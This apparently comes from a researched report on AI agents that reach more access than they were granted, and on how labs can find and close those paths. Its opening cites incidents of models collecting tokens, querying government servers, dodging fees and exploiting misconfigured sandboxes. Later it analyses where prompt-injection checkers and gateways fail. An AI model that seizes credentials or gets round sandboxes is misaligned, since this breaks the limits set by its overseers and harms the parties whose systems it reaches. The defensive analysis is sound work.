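The July cases resulted from a misconfiguration in an outside company's evaluation environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The October disclosure included more cases of agents acquiring tokens. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Claude Mythos 5, when asked to identify where a photo was taken, found access tokens and queried a government map's server directly. In another task, the model requested a token from a state agency's site to get data without paying the required fee.

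Anthropic dropped some evaluations, moved others offline and restricted several of the tools its models use to reach the internet. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the company also moved high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger sandboxes and built a classifier that blocks a model's action if the model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. Anthropic's review of recent internal evaluations found no model that had broken through the sandbox boundary to reach unauthorised external resources, but it found that models had exploited several misconfigured sandboxes.

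Anthropic stated in its July disclosure that these evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. This is one of the few public statements about what a developer's agents can't reach. It may well be true, but OpenAI had also considered its evaluation environment isolated, and it is hard to verify that no path exists without seeing how the developer looked for one.

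Google DeepMind and Meta do not appear to have published comparable accounts of their own agents' access. This doesn't mean their agents have had fewer incidents, since Anthropic found most of its cases only after it started looking.

### How much the disclosures can establish

Developers decide which incidents to publish. According to The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing*, Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki and other sites, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed until then. A count of published incidents therefore partly measures how willing a company is to look for and report them. Anthropic's longer list may reflect more openness, more incidents or both.

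A company can also be wrong about its own record. The case Anthropic disclosed in September dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, but the company didn't find it until August. Before that disclosure, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic hadn't fully answered whether the first three incidents were the only ones, or which models and dates its review covered.

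Outside reviewers provide some check. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. METR was more confident in this conclusion because the model had already been public for weeks without a major incident. The January incident doesn't contradict that observation, since it happened in testing rather than public use, but it shows that a serious incident can go unnoticed for months.

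Reviewers also depend on what companies let them see. METR's 91-page report on the Hugging Face hack used only part of OpenAI's data, according to The Standard. Anthropic has promised METR broad access for its investigation of the Claude incidents, including permission for employees to share confidential information. thezvi notes that the trust with authority to request an external review of the August Risk Report hadn't done so.

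Redaction removes some of the most useful details. Anthropic says it withholds text that could directly increase misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information. It shows the redacted text to technical employees and some outside reviewers, and asks reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. This is a reasonable compromise because publishing a list of open paths could help an attacker or an agent use them. But the public can't tell whether a redacted caveat about weight security is minor or makes the control ineffective.

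Several of the incidents also happened after OpenAI and Anthropic had turned off protections they normally use, to measure what their models could do. OpenAI found in preliminary tests that its usual coding software and instructions could cut attempts to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure to less than 1% of the rate without them. The July incident is therefore poor evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would do the same, but it is better evidence about access, because instructions to a model don't close a network route. The token collection and the cluster case happened during internal use rather than in safety tests, which makes them more relevant to everyday work.

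Pre-release tests can't yet replace limits on access. After investigating its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has added tests for the behaviours it found, but says it is still difficult to identify the most concerning behaviours in advance.

None of these disclosures compares all the access an agent was granted with everything it could reach. Anthropic describes controls on weights and the coverage of its monitors, and OpenAI describes the routes its agents took and the restrictions it added afterwards. A full comparison would start from a named agent's permissions and list every path to weights or monitoring, including paths that need approval and paths no agent has used. A company could publish how many such paths there are and how many it has closed without revealing where they are.

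## How can access paths be removed and the remaining gap tracked?

A defender can close a path by removing any one of its edges, so the best edge to remove is the one the company needs least. In the example laboratory, agent A can reach the weights because it writes tests in repository E, runner R executes them every night, and R can read the checkpoint store W. A needs to write tests to do its job, and R needs to read W to evaluate the newest model, so the edge to remove is R's execution of unreviewed code.

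### Repairs and their costs

Each kind of path has a repair that removes its characteristic edge:

| What creates the path | Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's code runs under a stronger account | Run unreviewed code under an account without sensitive rights | Speed: tests that need the weights wait for a reviewer |
| Someone else's credential is in the agent's environment | Keep credentials in a separate service that makes permitted requests | Visibility: logs may show the service's name instead of the agent's |
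| An agent works under a person's login or a shared account | Give the agent its own identity and short-lived tokens | Upkeep: somebody has to run the system that issues and revokes tokens |
| A tool acts on requests with its own rights | Make the tool check the requester's rights | Upkeep: every type of request needs a rule |
| One account can change monitoring alone | Require independent approval | Speed: urgent repairs wait too |

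The burden of code review is growing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. The paper also cites Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if staff can't keep up with Claude. In the leading open-source AI projects it analyzed, the amount of code had risen while the number of human review comments per line had fallen. If a laboratory requires review before the nightly run, its reviewers may approve tests they haven't really read.

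It could avoid some of this by separating the weights from the tests. One service would load the model, and A's test code would send it questions and receive answers under an account that can't open W. This works for most tests of a model's answers, but not for tests that examine its internal calculations. The service also becomes a deputy, so a defender has to check what other requests it will carry out.

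Short-lived tokens can reduce an agent's reach a great deal if they cover only the current task. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a broker that issues a narrower token each time one agent delegates work to another. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a compromised sub-agent with an ordinary shared token could reach all 8,100 possible actions. With the broker's tokens it could reach 1.5 on average. The size of the reduction mostly reflects how they set up the simulation, but it is useful that the second number depends on the task and doesn't grow with the company. (Both work for VotalAI, which sells a related product.)

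The broker takes a few millionths of a second per decision, so the main burden is upkeep. Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine existing standards and technologies and found that none meets all eight of their requirements, so a company has to combine several. Their tokens are also only as secure as the identities they depend on. If A could use the identity of another program on workstation H, it could use that program's tokens too.

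The simplest repair for the ticket bot B is to remove its right to change the monitor settings M. Engineers would then have to exclude machines from monitoring by hand. If the laboratory wants to keep the feature, B must check the requester's rights, and somebody has to update its rules whenever B gains a new type of ticket.

An approval should cover one exact change. In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), the approver issues a token tied to the action, its target and its details, which expires and works only once. Permission to exclude machine 7 from monitoring therefore can't be used for machine 8. The design also refuses any action that it can't first record in a separate log. This protects the record, but if the log store fails, engineers may be unable to repair the monitor until the store is working again.

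Each log entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old entry causes a mismatch with the next one. Deleting the newest entries causes no mismatch. To guard against that, the company has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere else or use storage that doesn't allow deletion.

### Choke points and minimum cuts

Suppose 40 agents can write to E. Removing their write access would take 40 changes. But all 40 paths to W pass through the connection from E to R, so one rule limiting what R may execute closes them all. That connection is a choke point, an edge or node whose removal breaks many paths.

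A minimum cut is the smallest set of edges whose removal leaves no path from the agent to the asset. A defender can also score each edge by how hard it is to give up and look for the cut with the lowest total score. Edges that the company can't do without get an infinite score. In the example, these would be A's right to write to E and R's right to read W, so the lowest-scoring cut on that path is the connection between E and R.

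A has two paths that need no approval, one to W through E and R, and one to M through B. They share no edge, so the laboratory needs at least two repairs. Reviewing code before the nightly run prevents A from completing the path to W alone. Removing B's right to change M closes the unapproved path to M, leaving only the route through token K and a reviewer's approval.

A program can find a minimum cut by treating the edges as pipes. Each pipe's capacity is a weight representing how hard that edge is to remove, and the program calculates the most water that could flow from the agent to the asset. All the water has to cross every cut, so the flow can't exceed the total weight of any cut. The program keeps adding flow, rerouting earlier flow where that helps, until it can add no more. Extra water can then reach only part of the graph, and every edge leading out of that part is full. Those edges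 form a cut whose total weight equals the flow, so no cut can have a lower weight.

*Defending with Shared Resources on a Network* (2019) cites a method that does this calculation in time roughly proportional to the number of nodes multiplied by the number of edges, even for the hardest graphs. To protect W and M together, the defender adds an artificial node that both lead to and runs the calculation once. The answer covers only the edges in the graph, so a key that nobody recorded can bypass a perfect cut.

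Partial protection can be harder to plan than a full cut. A laboratory that can't block every path might want to remove just enough edges that each remaining path has at least five steps, to give its monitors more chances to notice an agent using it. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) cites a proof that finding the fewest such edges is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

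### Steps that need several conditions

Finding the smallest cut also becomes NP-hard once some steps have more than one prerequisite. Suppose A can reach a hundred tokens. No single token opens W, but certain pairs do. To protect W, the laboratory has to revoke at least one token from every such pair. If the pairs are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 1 and 4, revoking token 1 is enough. With hundreds of overlapping pairs, each choice changes which other tokens the laboratory still needs to revoke. Finding the smallest set of tokens to revoke is the vertex cover problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

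Barrère, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *MaxSAT Evaluation 2019*, studied the general case for industrial control systems. They ask which components an attacker would have to disable to stop a machine at the lowest cost. A defender who wants to stop an agent reaching an asset has the same problem. In their example, a controller needs either sensor A and program B, or program B and sensor C:

| What the attacker disables | Cost |
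|---|---|
| Program B | 5 |
| Sensors A and C | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| The controller itself | 10 |

Program B is a choke point because both alternatives depend on it, but disabling the two sensors takes fewer resources. A defender who always removed the most connected item would use more resources than necessary here.

Barrère and colleagues turned each graph into a logical formula and gave it to a general-purpose solver. On a 2018 laptop, the solver took less than nine seconds for each of 80 randomly generated graphs with between 5,000 and 20,000 nodes. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so the problem is still worth trying to solve. However, the company network in *Heat-ray* had about 352,000 nodes, and real graphs may have a structure that makes them harder to solve than random ones.

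A different difficulty arises when one repair removes many edges. Jha, Sheyner and Wing's *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (2002) labels each edge with the type of attack it represents, so preventing that attack removes every edge with that label. Similarly, revoking a service account's key removes the edges from every machine that has a copy. The paper shows that finding the smallest set of attacks to prevent is NP-complete, and so as hard as vertex cover, even though each edge in its graph can be followed on its own.

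Checking a proposed set of repairs is much easier. The program deletes the edges that the repairs would remove and computes the reach again, which takes linear time. Jha and colleagues also give a simple way to find a reasonably small set: repeatedly choose the repair that breaks the most remaining combinations of attacks. The result is at most

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d

times as large as the smallest possible set, where d is the largest number of combinations that any one repair breaks. If d is 1,000, the limit is about 7.5 times. That is a loose guarantee, but it holds for every graph.

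A laboratory can avoid the problem if approvals are the only steps with several conditions and it is willing to rely on them. It can then leave those steps out and find the minimum cut of what remains. The two repairs in the example come from this calculation.

### Limiting authority at run time

The repairs above change the connections between accounts, programs and tools. Another approach puts a checker between the agent and its tools to allow or block each action as the agent works. The checker runs outside the model, so text that misleads the model can't make the checker allow an action.

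*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which builds a small graph during each task. SEAgent adds an edge whenever information passes between a user, an agent, a tool or a database, and checks the graph against a set of rules before each tool call. One rule prevents an unverified agent from causing a call to any tool above low sensitivity, even through another agent.

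No attack succeeded against SEAgent on two standard collections of prompt-injection tests. On one of them, AgentDojo, 39% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. There is much less evidence on confused deputies, which Ji and colleagues tested in a single case study where a web-browsing agent asked a smart-lock agent to open a door. SEAgent made the agent modestly less useful. With SEAgent's memory component on, the agent got 68% of tool calls right on a general benchmark, compared with 73% without protection.

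SEAgent assumes that tools are trustworthy and that an agent exceeds its authority only when hostile input prompts it to. Anthropic's staff saw agents collecting tokens with no sign of an attacker, so a laboratory can't rely on the second assumption. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule covers, and its labels don't change while it runs. A laboratory would probably label its own agent A as trusted, in which case the rule about unverified agents wouldn't stop A's ticket to B.

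Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* assumes that the model is already compromised. A gateway holds a signed record of what the session may do. When one agent delegates to another, the second receives only the rights allowed by both the first agent's authority and its own role. The gateway also forbids certain combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an external email, even if the agent may do either alone.

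To test this, Muruaga inserted the attacker's chosen tool call into AgentDojo tasks after the agent's first legitimate step. He also ran the gateway's rules on the InjecAgent benchmark:

| Type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data out (AgentDojo) | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data (AgentDojo) | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records (AgentDojo) | 90.5% | 12.1% |
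| Stealing data (InjecAgent) | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm (InjecAgent) | 100% | 60.4% |

The figure in the last row is high because those attacks need only one permitted action, and the gateway doesn't check the details of permitted actions, such as which account a payment goes to. It also doesn't track actions across sessions, so an attack that reads data in one session and sends it in another gets through. The list of forbidden combinations must be complete too. When Muruaga removed one pair, the success rate for stealing data rose from zero to 39.9%.

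The gateway reduced completion of legitimate tasks more than SEAgent did. The completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when Muruaga simulated a person granting approvals, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused everything that needed approval.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a capability that lists its purpose, the data it may use, the operations it may perform and the places it may send results. An agent can pass on part of its authority but never add to it, and cancelling a task cancels everything delegated from it. The cancellation rule matters for work queues, where an agent may start a job after someone has cancelled the task that created it.

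In a test of DelegateGuard on 45 attacked workflows with a small open model, data leaked in 38 workflows without protection and in nine with DelegateGuard, while all 45 matching legitimate tasks succeeded. All nine leaks were in code review, where the agent was supposed to post comments that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any checker that ignores content has this limit. It receives identical inputs for a harmless comment and for one containing a secret, so it must give the same answer for both. In a related test, a checker that read the content stopped every leak but let only 20% of legitimate tasks finish.

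The protection DelegateGuard provides also depends on the grant it receives. When the researchers added one convenient external address to the permitted destinations, 30 of 45 attacks got through. DelegateGuard controls only the actions that pass through it, so an agent that can open its own network connections can bypass it.

None of these systems was built for CI pipelines. Applied to the example laboratory, their designs suggest that several paths would stay open:

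| | A's code running under R | A token left on H | A's request to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | Open, because R runs the code after the task has ended | Open unless a rule covers it | Open if the laboratory labels A as trusted |
| Bounded Agents | Open, because R runs the code in another session | Closed only for requests that pass through the gateway | Closed only if B uses authority passed on by A |
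| DelegateGuard | Open, because A may edit E and the checker ignores what it writes | Closed only for requests that pass through the checker | Closed only if B uses authority passed on by A |

The first column follows from the same reasoning as the proof about comments. If a checker lets A write tests but doesn't read them, it can't distinguish an ordinary test from one that opens the weights. Restricting R to A's permissions would close the path, but then the nightly evaluation couldn't load the model.

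### An indicator of the gap

No company or standards body appears to have published a measure of how far an agent's actual access exceeds the access it was granted, though parts of one exist. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agents, cites earlier work that defines the scope of an action's impact as every resource that the subject performing the action can access in a permission graph.

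The nearest relative is the "effective autonomy" in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, which counts the actions of every other agent that an agent can influence. Two agents count as connected if they can communicate, or if one can write something the other reads, and if the possible effect is above a threshold that the company chooses. The paper measures that effect by how far apart two actions are in the organisation:

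d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both actions, with the whole company at depth zero, and F ranges from 1 to 2 depending on how sensitive the resources are. Two actions in different divisions score at least 0.5, and two whose smallest shared unit is a division score at most 0.25. The score helps find agents whose combined access crosses an important boundary. But it measures influence between agents, and it wouldn't reveal a key in a settings file or the route by which A reads W.

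An indicator for weights and monitoring could combine the computed reach with the permission list that Chan and colleagues propose. What follows is a synthesis of the two, which nobody has yet tested. For each agent, the gap is the set of rights over critical assets that the agent can reach but that its nominal list doesn't include:

Gap = (Reach ∩ Critical rights) \ Nominal rights

The company would calculate this twice, once as if reviewers refused every request and once as if they approved every request. For each right in the gap it would record the path with the fewest approvals, and the shortest such path if there are several. Length alone would be misleading, because a two-step path with a careful reviewer may deserve less attention than a five-step path with none. For agent A, the record would look like this:

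| Right | On A's list? | Before the two repairs | After the two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read W | No | A → E → R → W, no approval | Same path, one code review |
| Change W | No | No path found | No path found |
| Change M | No | A → B → M, no approval | A → H → K → M, one approval |

The gap without approvals falls from two rights to none, but the gap with approvals stays at two. A laboratory that published only the first figure would hide how much now depends on two people's attention. It could also lower that figure by adding approvals that nobody takes seriously, so it should report how often reviewers catch test requests they should refuse.

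The company would need to update the record after any change in access, including a new grant, a new key, an edited workflow or a new function in a tool. Each result should include the age of its oldest records. Agents that can influence each other, such as A and the approving agent D, need a joint result as well as individual ones.

Staff should also test a sample of paths, with the asset owner's permission. They could put a harmless marker file in W with the same permissions as the weights and check whether an unreviewed test can open it. The sample should include paths that the company believes it has closed. If 60 of these, chosen at random, are all closed, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the supposedly closed paths are open, because 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.046. This estimate doesn't cover paths that are missing from the graph.

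### Who could verify it

A company's security team knows its systems best but would be assessing its own work. An outside auditor would need the raw records, not just the finished graph, to recompute the reach and look for connections the company hadn't drawn. Current arrangements don't always provide these records. Bodkin and colleagues point out that AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, doesn't require access to a developer's code, development process or staff. They contrast it with a 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues for four levels of assurance. From the second level up, auditors would get months of deep access, including interviews.

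Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors work inside the laboratories. The staff responsible for a piece of research would have to explain it without help from AI, and work on it would stop if they couldn't. The audits are meant to check human understanding in general, but they would also test the new approval on A's path to W. If the engineer who approved a test can't explain what it does, the review has done little to close that path.

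The company should show the open paths only to auditors, because a published list could help an attacker or an agent. It should publish only the number of rights in each gap, with and without approvals. A total above zero confirms that a path exists, but without the totals outsiders would have to take the company's word for its progress. The company could describe individual paths later, once it has closed them and checked that no similar ones remain. The graph needs the same protection as a critical asset, so the company should also check which of its agents can reach it.

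### Legal requirements

California's *SB 53* requires large developers of the most capable AI models to publish a safety framework and follow it. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* says the framework must explain how the company governs its internal use of these models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the framework must also describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties".

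Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential, and an amendment removed the assessments from the public disclosure requirements, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The law firm ZwillGen says companies may redact details from the documents they do publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The confidential summaries would be a natural place to report a gap between granted and actual access, but the law doesn't require developers to do so.

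Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for makers of the most capable models to protect unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders, and it includes a model copying itself out among the threats. Like SB 53, the code calls for security measures and a description of them, but a developer could describe its controls accurately under either text without calculating what its agents can reach.
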